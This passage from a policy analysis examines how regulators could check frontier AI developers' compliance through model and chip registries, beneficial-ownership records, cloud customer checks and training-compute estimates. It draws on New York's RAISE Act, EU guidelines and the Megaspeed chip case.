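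McKernon and colleagues propose fining developers a percentage of annual turnover for not complying. They would also require organisations that use frontier models to check that those models are on the registry. A business customer could then discover a missing entry without relying on the developer. This would make the registry more complete for models on the market, but not for models without outside customers.

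### A registry of chip owners

Sastry and colleagues propose an international chip registry in which manufacturers and sellers would report each transfer of chips, including resales, and each chip would have a unique identifier. Officials could then look up how many chips a company owned, but not whether someone else was renting them.

A chip registry would be more useful alongside a detailed model registry. Suppose a developer registers a model trained with 10^26 FLOP over 90 days and says it used its own H100s. At 40% utilisation, it would have needed about 32,500. If the chip registry showed that the company owned only 10,000 at the time, either the model entry or the ownership record would need correcting. If the developer said it had rented the chips, an official could check the cloud provider's holdings instead.

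Each sale also involves two parties, so a buyer could not keep a purchase out of the registry if the seller reported it. This helps most with first sales by the few companies that design AI chips. Resales involve many more companies, and a buyer and seller who both wanted to hide a transfer could agree not to report it.

### Presence and absence

A registry entry is good evidence that a company made a particular statement on a particular date, and it gives officials someone to hold to that statement. McKernon and colleagues compare this with ordinary company registration, which names an agent authorised to receive legal papers and so makes it possible to start a case. In New York, a company that registers as a frontier developer has to pay fees and will find it hard to deny later that the law applies to it, so few companies are likely to register without cause, although one close to a threshold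 might do so as a precaution.

A registry entry is much weaker evidence that its contents are true if no one checks them. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which keeps a database of organisations that handle certain dangerous substances, confirms registered information through inspections and runs background checks on key people. The RAISE Act does not provide for inspections of data centres or training records.

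Absence is harder to interpret. Either the company has done nothing that the registration rule covers, or it has and did not file. The weight of a missing entry depends on how reliably covered companies file. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain company should be on a list. If 90% of covered companies file, the company's absence cuts that chance to about 4%:

(0.30 × 0.10) ÷ (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70) ≈ 0.04.

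If only half of them file, the chance is still about 18%. These numbers are invented, but a real official would have the same problem, because a list of the companies that filed doesn't show how many should have.

Companies usually hold the documents that would show whether the law covers them. The National Law Review advises businesses to prepare a "coverage memorandum" recording how they classified their models, their assumptions about compute, their affiliates' revenue, their connections to New York and any exceptions. A regulator could use this memorandum to distinguish a company that the law does not cover from one that has ignored it, but the RAISE Act does not require companies to submit one. If its rule-making powers extend that far, DIGIT could narrow this gap by requiring any large AI company that believes it is exempt to submit a short statement of its reasons.

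### Openness and secrecy

A public registry lets people outside the regulator look for omissions. A customer may notice that a model it uses is missing, and an engineer may know that their employer has trained a model large enough to require registration. If the registry is confidential, they cannot tell whether there is an omission to report.

McKernon and colleagues warn that detailed entries could expose trade secrets such as a model's design, training methods or data sources. Rivals could copy these, and so could people who don't know how to develop a powerful model safely. Publishing technical details might also intensify the race between developers. A public record of chip locations could help thieves or saboteurs choose a target.

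These risks are a stronger reason to protect training methods, security arrangements and plans for unreleased models than to hide the name of a released model or its developer, which customers already know. Total training compute falls in between, because it reveals something about a developer's spending and strategy, but Epoch AI already publishes estimates for some models, including Grok 4. A sensible registry would publish the names of developers and released models, with the date of each filing, and keep most technical details for the regulator. McKernon and colleagues also recommend a confidential and secure registry, although customers would need to see at least the names of registered models to carry out the check that the paper proposes.

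The RAISE Act already protects some information in this way. Developers can redact trade secrets and security details from the safety documents they publish, but they must normally describe the kind of information they removed and why, and keep the original for five years. Incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from the state's freedom of information law. Disclosure statements are not given the same exemption, so a member of the public could request one, although the state might still be able to withhold parts of it under the freedom of information law's general exceptions.

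## What can beneficial-ownership records reveal about who controls the computing power?

A company's share register names its legal owners, the people or firms that hold its shares on paper. If a lawyer holds shares for a client and votes as the client instructs, the lawyer is the legal owner and the client is the beneficial owner. Regulators want to know who the beneficial owner is because a company that looks independent may belong to another developer, a foreign state or a buyer under export restrictions. But ownership records rarely show how many chips a company can use, since developers rent much of their computing power.

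A share normally gives its holder a vote and a claim on the company's profits. Companies can separate the two by issuing some shares that carry only votes and others that carry only a claim on profits. A legal definition of beneficial ownership therefore has to specify which of the two counts.

### New York's ownership clause

If a large frontier developer or its ultimate parent is privately or closely held, the disclosure statement required by section 1428 must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more at the time of filing or did so during the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the threshold is 50% and the statement need not list past owners.

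The five-year rule stops an investor from avoiding the record by selling just before the developer files. But the clause covers "persons or entities", whereas laws against money laundering usually require the names of individuals. A developer could therefore list a holding company and leave officials unable to tell who owns or controls it.

The text published by the New York State Senate defines an affiliate by control, but its list of definitions does not include "beneficially own" or "interest". This matters most when someone owns a developer through another company. Suppose a fund has 40% of a holding company, which has 12% of a developer. Multiplying the stakes gives the fund's share:

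0.40 × 0.12 = 0.048, or 4.8%.

The holding company would appear on the list with its 12%, but the fund would fall just below the 5% threshold. It would need to own almost 42% of the holding company to reach it. Other definitions, some already in use elsewhere, could give a different result.

| Way of counting | Stake attributed to the fund | Above 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the stakes | 4.8% | No |
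| Multiply, then add other holdings, such as 0.5% held directly | 5.3% | Yes |
| Count shares whose votes or sale the fund can direct, as US securities law does | 12% if it can direct the holding company's shares | Only if it has that power |
| Count the holding company's shares in full if the fund has a majority stake in it, as UK company law does | None at 40%, unless the fund controls it in another way | No |
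| Apply the 5% threshold separately at each level | 40% of the holding company, which has 12% of the developer | Yes |

The test in US securities law depends on who the other investors are. If the remaining 60% of the holding company belongs to hundreds of small shareholders, the fund may be able to choose most of the directors and decide how the company votes, but probably not if one rival owns the whole 60%. The RAISE Act also counts a group acting in concert as a person, so DIGIT, the office that receives the statements, might treat the fund and an allied investor as one owner.

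DIGIT could resolve much of this by putting a definition on its form. A diagram of the whole ownership chain would be more useful to it than a list of names. The New York State Senate text does not make clear whether DIGIT will publish the owners' names.

### What happens when a developer lists its shares

When registration becomes compulsory on 1 January 2027, OpenAI will have to list its 5% owners because it is still private, while Anthropic, as a public company, will have to list only its 50% owners. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported on 1 December that OpenAI had postponed its offering. SpaceX, which owns the Colossus data centres, went public in June, according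 to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

The higher threshold removes Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's largest investors, from the records. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives the stakes Anthropic expected them to hold after its listing, though it later enlarged the offering. Both hold Class N shares, which generally have no vote.

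Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters. Founder LLC, whose first members are the seven co-founders, holds that share. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, holds a single Class T share that lets it elect a majority of the board. Neither share gives its holder a claim on profits.

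| Party | Position after the listing | On a 5% list? | On a 50% list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 14.7% of the stock, generally no vote | Yes | No |
| Google | 13.7% of the stock, generally no vote | Yes | No |
| Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes, no claim on profits | Only if votes count as an interest | Only if votes count as an interest |
| Each co-founder | About 3.2% of Class A shares and one vote of seven in Founder LLC | Only if votes count as an interest | No |
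| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of seven directors, no claim on profits | Probably not | Probably not |

If DIGIT reads "interest" as a share of the profits, Anthropic's list of owners could be empty. If it counts votes, the list would include Founder LLC, but the statute does not clearly require naming the people behind it. Each co-founder's seventh of the 50.1% is about 7.2% of the general vote. Because that is above 5%, the same co-founders could be listed for a private company but not for a public one.

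The count also depends on shares that an investor could acquire later. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reports that Amazon would hold 23.8% if it converted all its notes, a form of loan that can turn into shares. An ownership cap, which Amazon chose not to waive, keeps its actual holding lower. For individuals, the prospectus counts certain options and voting rights over other people's shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the total for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, includes 4.6 million shares held by charitable funds because he controls their voting rights.

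The public has nevertheless learned more about Anthropic's owners from the listing than it is likely to learn from New York's register, because US securities law required a detailed prospectus. That requirement may be why New York's rule is lighter. However, the prospectus shows holdings only on particular dates. Later changes in the Amazon and Google stakes will be harder to follow, because the US rules that make investors report holdings above 5% apply only to voting shares.

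OpenAI's record could change in the same way. Its first statement should name present and past 5% owners, and DIGIT would keep that statement after a listing. If OpenAI renewed the statement as a public company, it would only have to name owners of 50% or more. An investor could then build a 30% stake without appearing in the New York record.

### Owners, directors and users of chips

Even a complete list of Anthropic's shareholders would not identify the owners of the hardware that trains its models. In an announcement carried by GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, Anthropic describes agreements with Amazon for up to five gigawatts of new capacity, with Google and the chip designer Broadcom for another five, and with SpaceX for access to chips in Colossus 1 and 2. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power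 and infrastructure.

Control of a cluster that Anthropic rents is divided among several parties. Anthropic's staff decide what to train on it and answer to a board. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and Founder LLC's votes can decide the other three seats. The cluster's owner physically possesses the chips and can in principle cut off access, although a contract may limit when.

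Amazon and Google both own part of Anthropic and supply its computing power. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic describes them as investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors. Amazon cannot vote as a shareholder, but its supply contract could still give it considerable influence, which an official who saw only the shareholder list might miss.

A search for the owner of Colossus would lead to SpaceX's shareholders but not to Anthropic, a customer of the data centre. To connect a data centre's owner with its user, a regulator needs the rental agreement, or at least the customer's name, the number of chips and the rental dates, but section 1428 lists none of these.

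### General company registers

Many countries already keep registers of beneficial owners, mainly to fight money laundering and tax evasion. These registers could help identify the company behind a chip purchase or a data centre, but most list only owners with stakes well above 5%, and several have recently become less useful.

In the United States, the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crime bureau. The law defined a beneficial owner as anyone who owned or controlled at least 25% of a company or exercised substantial control over it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States from reporting. Foreign companies that register to do business in a US state still have to report, but they do not have to name American owners.

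The exemption made little difference to the largest developers, because the Act already excluded publicly traded companies and most firms with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in revenue and a US office. It matters more for private companies with few staff, which someone could set up to buy chips or lease a building. Without the exemption, FinCEN would have had the names of the people behind many of these companies.

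The European Union once required its members to open their ownership registers to everyone. In November 2022 the Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case about Luxembourg's register, because public access interfered too seriously with privacy and the protection of personal data. EU rules adopted in 2024 give access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists investigating money laundering, while authorities that fight financial crime keep their access. It is less clear whether the AI Office could use the registers to supervise AI models.

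The United Kingdom still publishes its register of "people with significant control" free of charge. It covers anyone who holds more than 25% of a company's shares or votes, can appoint or remove a majority of its board, or has significant influence in another way. The board test would matter for a structure like Anthropic's, because it can identify a controller with no claim on profits. But the register covers UK companies, so it would not apply to Anthropic's American parent. For years the registrar, Companies House, accepted most entries without checking people's identities. It began phasing in compulsory checks in November 2025.

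New York's own beneficial-ownership law for limited liability companies (LLCs) took effect in January 2026. It uses the federal Act's definitions, so the Treasury's exemption narrowed it as well. State legislators passed a bill to restore the wider coverage, but Governor Hochul vetoed it in December 2025. The law now covers only LLCs formed abroad that register to do business in New York. It does not apply to corporations such as Anthropic or to LLCs formed in the United States, as Founder LLC presumably was.

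The fund with 4.8% of a developer and the holding company with 12% would both be far below the 25% thresholds in all these laws. A regulator could find them in the registers only if they had some other form of control, such as the right to choose directors.

### Identity checks by cloud providers

A cloud provider knows which account is using its chips, even when it has never seen the customer's shareholder list. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim's *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposes that the US government make use of this by placing duties similar to those of banks on companies that rent out enough computing power to train a frontier model. Banks have long had to verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions.

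Under Egan and Heim's proposal, the government would set a compute threshold and adjust it as technology changes. Providers would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records and report high-risk cases. Most customers would stay below it. Egan and Heim also see an advantage over controls on chip sales, because a provider can limit how much compute a customer rents or suspend access, whereas a seller usually loses control of a chip after delivery.

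A customer could try to stay below the threshold by spreading its rentals across several providers. If five companies with the same hidden owner each used a different provider for a fifth of a 10^26 FLOP training run, each provider would see only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, though splitting the run would slow it down. Beneficial-ownership data would let an official connect the five customers if all the providers reported to the same office.

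Prosecutors in Singapore describe a similar division of purchases in a case about servers with restricted Nvidia hardware. According to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*, they allege that two companies bought 917 servers in 41 transactions and that the same man was a director of one and chief operating officer of the other. A court has yet to test the charges, but company records can reveal when two companies share an officer.

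The US Commerce Department proposed a narrower identity rule in January 2024. American cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners, using tests of 25% ownership and substantial control. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers that trained large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. The rule did not apply to American customers, so it would not have covered Anthropic's rental of chips from Amazon.

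The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The identity checks are based on a separate order, signed by President Trump in January 2021, which remained in force. No final rule appears to have followed. Cloud providers still check many customers for commercial reasons or to comply with sanctions, but the proposal does not entitle the government to regular reports on who is renting large clusters.

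### Megaspeed and its Nvidia chips

The dispute over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out AI computing power, is a test case for these records. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* (Shilov, October 2025) summarised a New York Times investigation into Megaspeed's purchase of about $2 billion of Nvidia processors. The company had allegedly made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China. At the H100's release price, $2 billion would buy about 59,000 chips, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 50 days, although part of the money would go to servers and networking.

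Singapore's company filings show when Megaspeed was founded and who legally owns it. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that the company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023. The filings therefore correct the date in Shilov's account, in which 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with state investors, created the Singapore unit in 2023. Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023, owns all of Megaspeed's shares, and the two companies have the same two listed officers.

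The disagreement about China is over the owners behind those names. US Senator Tom Cotton has called Megaspeed a spin-off of a Chinese government-owned company, according to International Business Times Australia's *Megaspeed International*. The old name is evidence of a past connection with 7Road but does not show who owns Megaspeed today. Swiftdata is itself a company, so its own owners would still have to be identified. Singapore keeps a register of companies' controllers, but only public authorities can search it. A five-year rule like New York's would have required Megaspeed to name anyone who held a large stake before Swiftdata.

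It is also unclear who ran the company. Khaleej Times cites media accounts that Alice Huang left as managing director in November 2023, after eight months. But Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that US officials interviewed Huang, then chief executive, in June 2025. A list of directors cannot settle this, because someone can run a company without being a registered director. A test of substantial control could cover such a person, but officials would need evidence of who gave the instructions, such as emails or bank mandates.

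Megaspeed's assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its cash flow statement shows less than $1 million spent on investments in 2024, so the company evidently did not pay for most of those assets with its own cash that year. It may have bought chips on credit, or another party may have financed them. A lender could have a strong claim over the hardware without owning any shares in the company.

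The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Mint reports that in May 2025 the department requested Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. US and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed that month. The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, but neither department has disclosed any charges. Singapore's police are also investigating. Megaspeed says it has always prioritized compliance with US export rules.

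Malaysia's records concern the possible movement of chips. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, rents space in data centres and can import AI chips without a permit, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*. Companies have needed a permit to export them since July 2025. The trade ministry says it never gave Speedmatrix one, so it is checking with customs whether any chips left anyway. The missing permit does not rule out an unauthorised export, or one before July 2025. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim has said there is no evidence that the hardware left Malaysia.

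On 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced that it had hired a US law firm to inventory its AI chips. Tom's Hardware notes that the company did not disclose how many it owns or what US officials had inspected. Comparing the inventory with Nvidia's sales records could show whether chips are missing. But Chinese companies could have rented chips over the internet while the chips stayed in Malaysia. Investigators would need Megaspeed's customer contracts, payment records and access logs to settle that allegation. The US identity rule would not have required Megaspeed, an independent foreign provider, to collect such information.

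## How accurately can training compute be estimated?

Ownership records can link a developer to the chips it uses, but an official applying a legal threshold also needs to know how many operations were used to train a model. A developer with good logs should be able to estimate this to within 30%, the margin the European Commission accepts. Outsiders who work from press reports can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. Developers and outsiders both either count the operations the model's design requires or work out how many operations the chips performed.

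### Counting operations from the model

A language model learns from text divided into tokens. For each token, the chips make a forward pass, in which the model predicts what comes next, and a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so the pass costs about two operations per parameter. The backward pass costs about twice as much. The total is about six operations per parameter per token:

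training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A model with 3 × 10^11 active parameters and 5 × 10^13 training tokens therefore needs about 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

A model's size alone is a poor guide to its training compute. In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a model with 600 million parameters was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. Another model has 3.8 billion parameters but was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, so it needed only 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

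Many recent models contain a large number of subnetworks, or "experts", and use only a few of them for each token. Only the parameters used for each token count towards training compute. If the model with 3 × 10^11 active parameters had 1.5 × 10^12 in total, an outsider who knew only the total would estimate 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the correct figure.

The formula that multiplies parameters by training tokens by six leaves out part of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in a text. The omitted part grows with the length of the text. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the detailed count gave 4.06 × 10^25, a difference of about 6%. Meta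 used texts of about 8,000 tokens for most of the training and texts of 131,000 tokens for only about 5% of it. The gap would be wider for a model trained mainly on very long texts.

Developers are unlikely to learn of this problem from the Commission's guidance. It allows the short formula for "large" models, which it defines as those with far more parameters than one-twelfth of the number of tokens they process at once. For texts of 131,000 tokens, one-twelfth is about 11,000, and every modern language model has far more parameters than that. The 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, which the Commission cites for the formula, instead compares the length of the text with the model's width, the number of values that represent each token inside the model. Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384, which is not far above 11,000, so by Kaplan's test its longest texts add noticeably to the compute.

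### Counting chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. For 40,000 H100s at 35% utilisation for 80 days, it gives

40,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.35 × 6,912,000 s ≈ 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

If the number of chips changes during training, the European Commission suggests calculating each period separately and adding the results.

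Utilisation is usually the hardest of the four numbers to estimate. Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. Across that range, 40,000 chips could have performed between 5.5 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 80 days. For one of its examples, the Commission took 370,000 H100-hours from the developer's published description but had to assume a utilisation of 50%, which gave 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 35%, the estimate would have been 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

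The number format can cause a larger error. An H100's peak speed doubles in 8-bit arithmetic, so if the developer had trained entirely in that format at 35% of the higher peak, the total would be 1.9 × 10^26 operations. The Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision.

To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again during the backward pass. The Commission leaves these repeated operations out of the total. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass, they perform about eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, so a developer that counted every operation would overstate the model's training compute by a third.

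### How errors combine

In a multiplication, independent errors partly cancel out, because one number may be too high while another is too low. To combine them, one squares the percentage errors, adds the squares and takes the square root. Suppose the chip count is uncertain by 5%, the time by 10% and the utilisation by 25%. The last figure means 25% of the estimate, so utilisation could be between about 26% and 44%. The combined error is

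√(0.05² + 0.10² + 0.25²) ≈ 0.27, or 27%.

The estimate of 9.6 × 10^25 then has a range from 7.0 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, which includes the 10^26 threshold in the California and New York laws. If these percentages are standard deviations and the errors are normally distributed, there is about a 44% chance that the run exceeded the threshold.

Better information about the chip count would hardly help, as the table shows. Better information about utilisation would help a great deal.

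| Error in chips | Error in time | Error in utilisation | Combined error | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 25% | 27% | 7.0 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 |
| None | 10% | 25% | 27% | 7.0 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 5% | 10% | 5% | 12% | 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 |
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 9.3 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25 |

Only in the last row, which is roughly what a developer with good logs might achieve, is the whole range below 10^26.

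The calculation doesn't work if the errors have a common cause. A company that wants to impress investors might exaggerate its cluster's size, running time and performance. If all three numbers are wrong in the same direction by the amounts in the first row, the true total could differ from the estimate by as much as 44%.

Leaving out a stage of training can matter more than any of these errors. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers, added only about 1% to the pre-training compute of Llama 3.1 405B. But they report that the Chinese developer DeepSeek devoted about 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 to post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. If 9 × 10^25 FLOP of pre-training made up 80% of a model's compute, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^26. California and New York count later training, so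 an estimate of pre-training alone would wrongly place this model below their threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

### What counts under the European rules

Under an annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer checking whether a model exceeds 10^25 FLOP should generally count all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes all computation that directly changes the model's parameters.

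| Activity | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Yes, under the general rule |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training other models whose weights go into the new model | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Evaluating the model or testing it for dangerous behaviour | No |
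| Exploratory research and failed experiments whose results the developer discards | No |
| Training a "parent" model for distillation, in which a new model learns from the parent's outputs | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as reward models | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

Synthetic data, which is training data that a model has generated, can take more compute to generate than to train on. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used to generate all 100. Suppose a model with 3 × 10^11 active parameters generates 10^13 tokens and the developer keeps a tenth of them. Generation needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, and takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the 10^12 tokens kept takes only 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

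The annex does not mention reinforcement learning by name. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Compute used for the adjustments clearly counts under the general rule, and compute used for the attempts probably does too, since they contribute to what the model learns. Leaving out the attempts could greatly reduce the total. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It needed about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and only 10^11 to learn from it. The ratio is different for language models, but an official would still need to know whether a developer had counted the attempts.

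Erben and colleagues proposed a narrower rule that would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data if a developer could reuse the data for other models. They reason that making such data is more like building a dataset than training a particular model. They also point out that nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model produced it. But the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count, and the Commission exempted only public data. A developer that buys answers from another company's closed model will find it hard to count the compute used to generate them, because it knows how many tokens it received but not the size of the model.

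### The 30% margin

Developers may use any method if, in their best judgement, the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The European Commission allows this margin because developers often have to make the estimate before training finishes. Developers must document their method, their assumptions and the uncertainty. An estimate with the 27% combined error calculated above would just qualify.

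Near the threshold, the margin is wide enough that an estimate may not show whether a model is above or below it. A developer that reports 2 × 10^25 FLOP is clearly over, because even 30% less would be 1.4 × 10^25. But a developer that estimates 9 × 10^24 could have used almost 1.2 × 10^25, and its estimate would still be acceptable. For any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25, the true figure could be on either side. Monitoring during training should eventually settle most of these cases.

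The European Commission can revise the guidelines whenever experience or technology makes this necessary, but it does not appear to have changed the counting rules so far. In August 2026 it still offered the July 2025 text for download. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems and left the core requirements unchanged, according to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

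### Checking a developer's figure

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had published enough detail. The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. An earlier study they cite found differences of up to a factor of two, partly because some of its inputs were guesses.

One proposal is for developers to report both estimates and for regulators to use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the mean is within about 18% of each. For the run described above, the estimates of 9.0 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25 give a mean of 9.3 × 10^25. The Commission did not adopt this proposal and lets developers choose one method.

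Close agreement between the figures is weaker evidence of accuracy if the developer calculated utilisation in the usual way. Engineers generally measure how many tokens the chips process per second, multiply by the operations each token requires, and divide by the chips' peak speed. The hardware estimate then already includes the parameter count and the number of tokens, so the two methods will agree even if the developer has misstated both. A regulator would learn more from figures from someone else, such as an electricity bill or the cloud provider's record of chip-hours.

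Erben and colleagues treat a disagreement of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller discrepancies are hard to interpret because honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. A developer that had used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could report half that amount, 9 × 10^24, and fall below the European threshold without an obvious contradiction. The researchers accept that comparing documents cannot reliably detect fraud, because the regulator could not verify the documents without access to the hardware, either directly or through a trusted third party.

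Cloud providers could supply some of this evidence from their billing records. The chips and hours a customer rented, combined with a generous utilisation figure, give an upper limit on the training compute it could have used there. This limit can be far above the compute used for any one model, and it excludes any part of a training run done with another provider. Billing records are weaker evidence when the provider and the developer belong to the same company.

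About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so Erben and colleagues expect the AI Office would often need help from other governments to obtain these records. As a voluntary alternative, they suggest that developers ask their cloud providers for the data and submit it as proof. Honest developers might welcome this, but one that had understated its compute would presumably not volunteer.

### What developers know and outsiders guess

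A developer's estimate improves as training approaches. According to Erben and colleagues, a company planning its infrastructure 3 to 12 months ahead knows the approximate size of the model and the most compute it could use, but the uncertainty is very high. Small test runs a few weeks before training improve the estimate. In the last two weeks or so before training, the company has fixed the design and committed the chips, and can estimate compute with high confidence. After training, it can replace the forecast with measurements.

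The usual logs cannot separate two programs that share one chip, so a developer that trains one model and runs another on the same hardware has to divide the total another way. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, something fails about every 30 minutes, and the individual logs would be too large to submit. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators accept averages for the whole cluster instead. The failures seem to matter little, since Llama 3's training had one about every three hours and they reduced utilisation by an estimated 1%.

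An outsider may have little more than a chip count from a news report. Erben and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s, an older Nvidia chip. The Commission uses a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the A100. With 20% utilisation and 60 days of training, the total is about 8 × 10^24 FLOP. With 60% utilisation and 120 days, it is about 4.7 × 10^25. Both sets of assumptions are ordinary, but the first total is below the European threshold and the second is nearly five times the threshold. Assuming 40% utilisation and 90 days gives 2.3 × 10^25, close to Epoch AI's published estimate of about 2 × 10^25.

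Epoch AI uses the operation count when a developer has disclosed a model's size and training data, and the hardware method when the developer has disclosed the chips used and the training time. For closed models it often has to combine company statements, press reports and comparisons with similar models. It expects 90% of the estimates it labels "confident" to be within a factor of three of the true value, 90% of those it labels "likely" to be within a factor of ten, and 90% of those it labels "speculative" to be within a factor of about thirty.

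Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and it could draw on unusually direct statements by the developer. In July 2025, xAI announced that it had trained the model on a cluster of 200,000 chips and had used reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. If all the chips were H100s running at 40% utilisation, they would need about 73 days to perform that much computation, compared with 146 days at 20% and 49 days at 60%. The estimate is therefore plausible, but confirming it would require knowing how long the run lasted and what share of the cluster xAI used.

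An uncertain estimate is good enough for some legal questions. A factor of three on either side of the 5 × 10^26 estimate for Grok 4 gives a range from about 1.7 × 10^26 to 1.5 × 10^27, all of it above the American threshold of 10^26. An official could therefore be fairly sure that Grok 4 had crossed the threshold. If the uncertainty were a factor of ten, the range would begin at 5 × 10^25 and the official could no longer be sure.

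GPT-5's training compute is harder to estimate because OpenAI has not published the model's size, the amount of training data or the length of training. Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year. It thought OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. Each major release had usually used more compute than the last, so outsiders who simply extended that trend would have overestimated the figure for GPT-5.

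The speed and price of a closed model offer clues to its size, but uncertainty about its size and training data produces a wide range of compute estimates. Suppose an analyst thinks a model has between 100 and 300 billion active parameters and was trained on 30 to 60 trillion tokens. The operation count gives anything from 1.8 × 10^25 to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, excluding any reinforcement learning. The analyst could say that the model was above the European threshold but not whether it had reached the American one.

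There is even less public information about the leading closed models of 2026. In mid-2026, the largest training run Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, which xAI had released a year earlier. Companies had opened much larger data centres in the meantime, so it seems more likely that developers had stopped disclosing enough to support an estimate than that none had used more compute.

Outside counts of models have the same weakness. The Stack reported that when the Commission published its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP, the Commission's rough indicator that a model is general-purpose. Another 126 might have been above that level, so Epoch AI was unsure about more than a third of the candidates. An official could use such a list to decide which companies to question, but would need each company's records to establish whether the rule applied.

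### From compute to capability

Even an exact figure for training compute would be only a rough guide to what a model can do. Models trained with more compute predict the next token more accurately, and Erben and colleagues cite data on 231 language models that show this clearly. Training compute also helps to predict a model's average score over many tests, but it is much less reliable for a single task, such as finding a software flaw, which may be what most worries a regulator.

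Algorithmic progress, meaning better training methods and model designs, lets developers achieve the same results with fewer operations. In an example from Erben and colleagues, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to answer 80% of the questions on a standard school mathematics test correctly. Researchers later raised the score of a model with only 1.3 billion parameters from 45% to 68% by training it on good synthetic data, which used about 2% as much compute as its original training. Small models still tend to reason less flexibly across subjects than large ones, but an official who saw only a 2% rise in compute would not have expected such an improvement.

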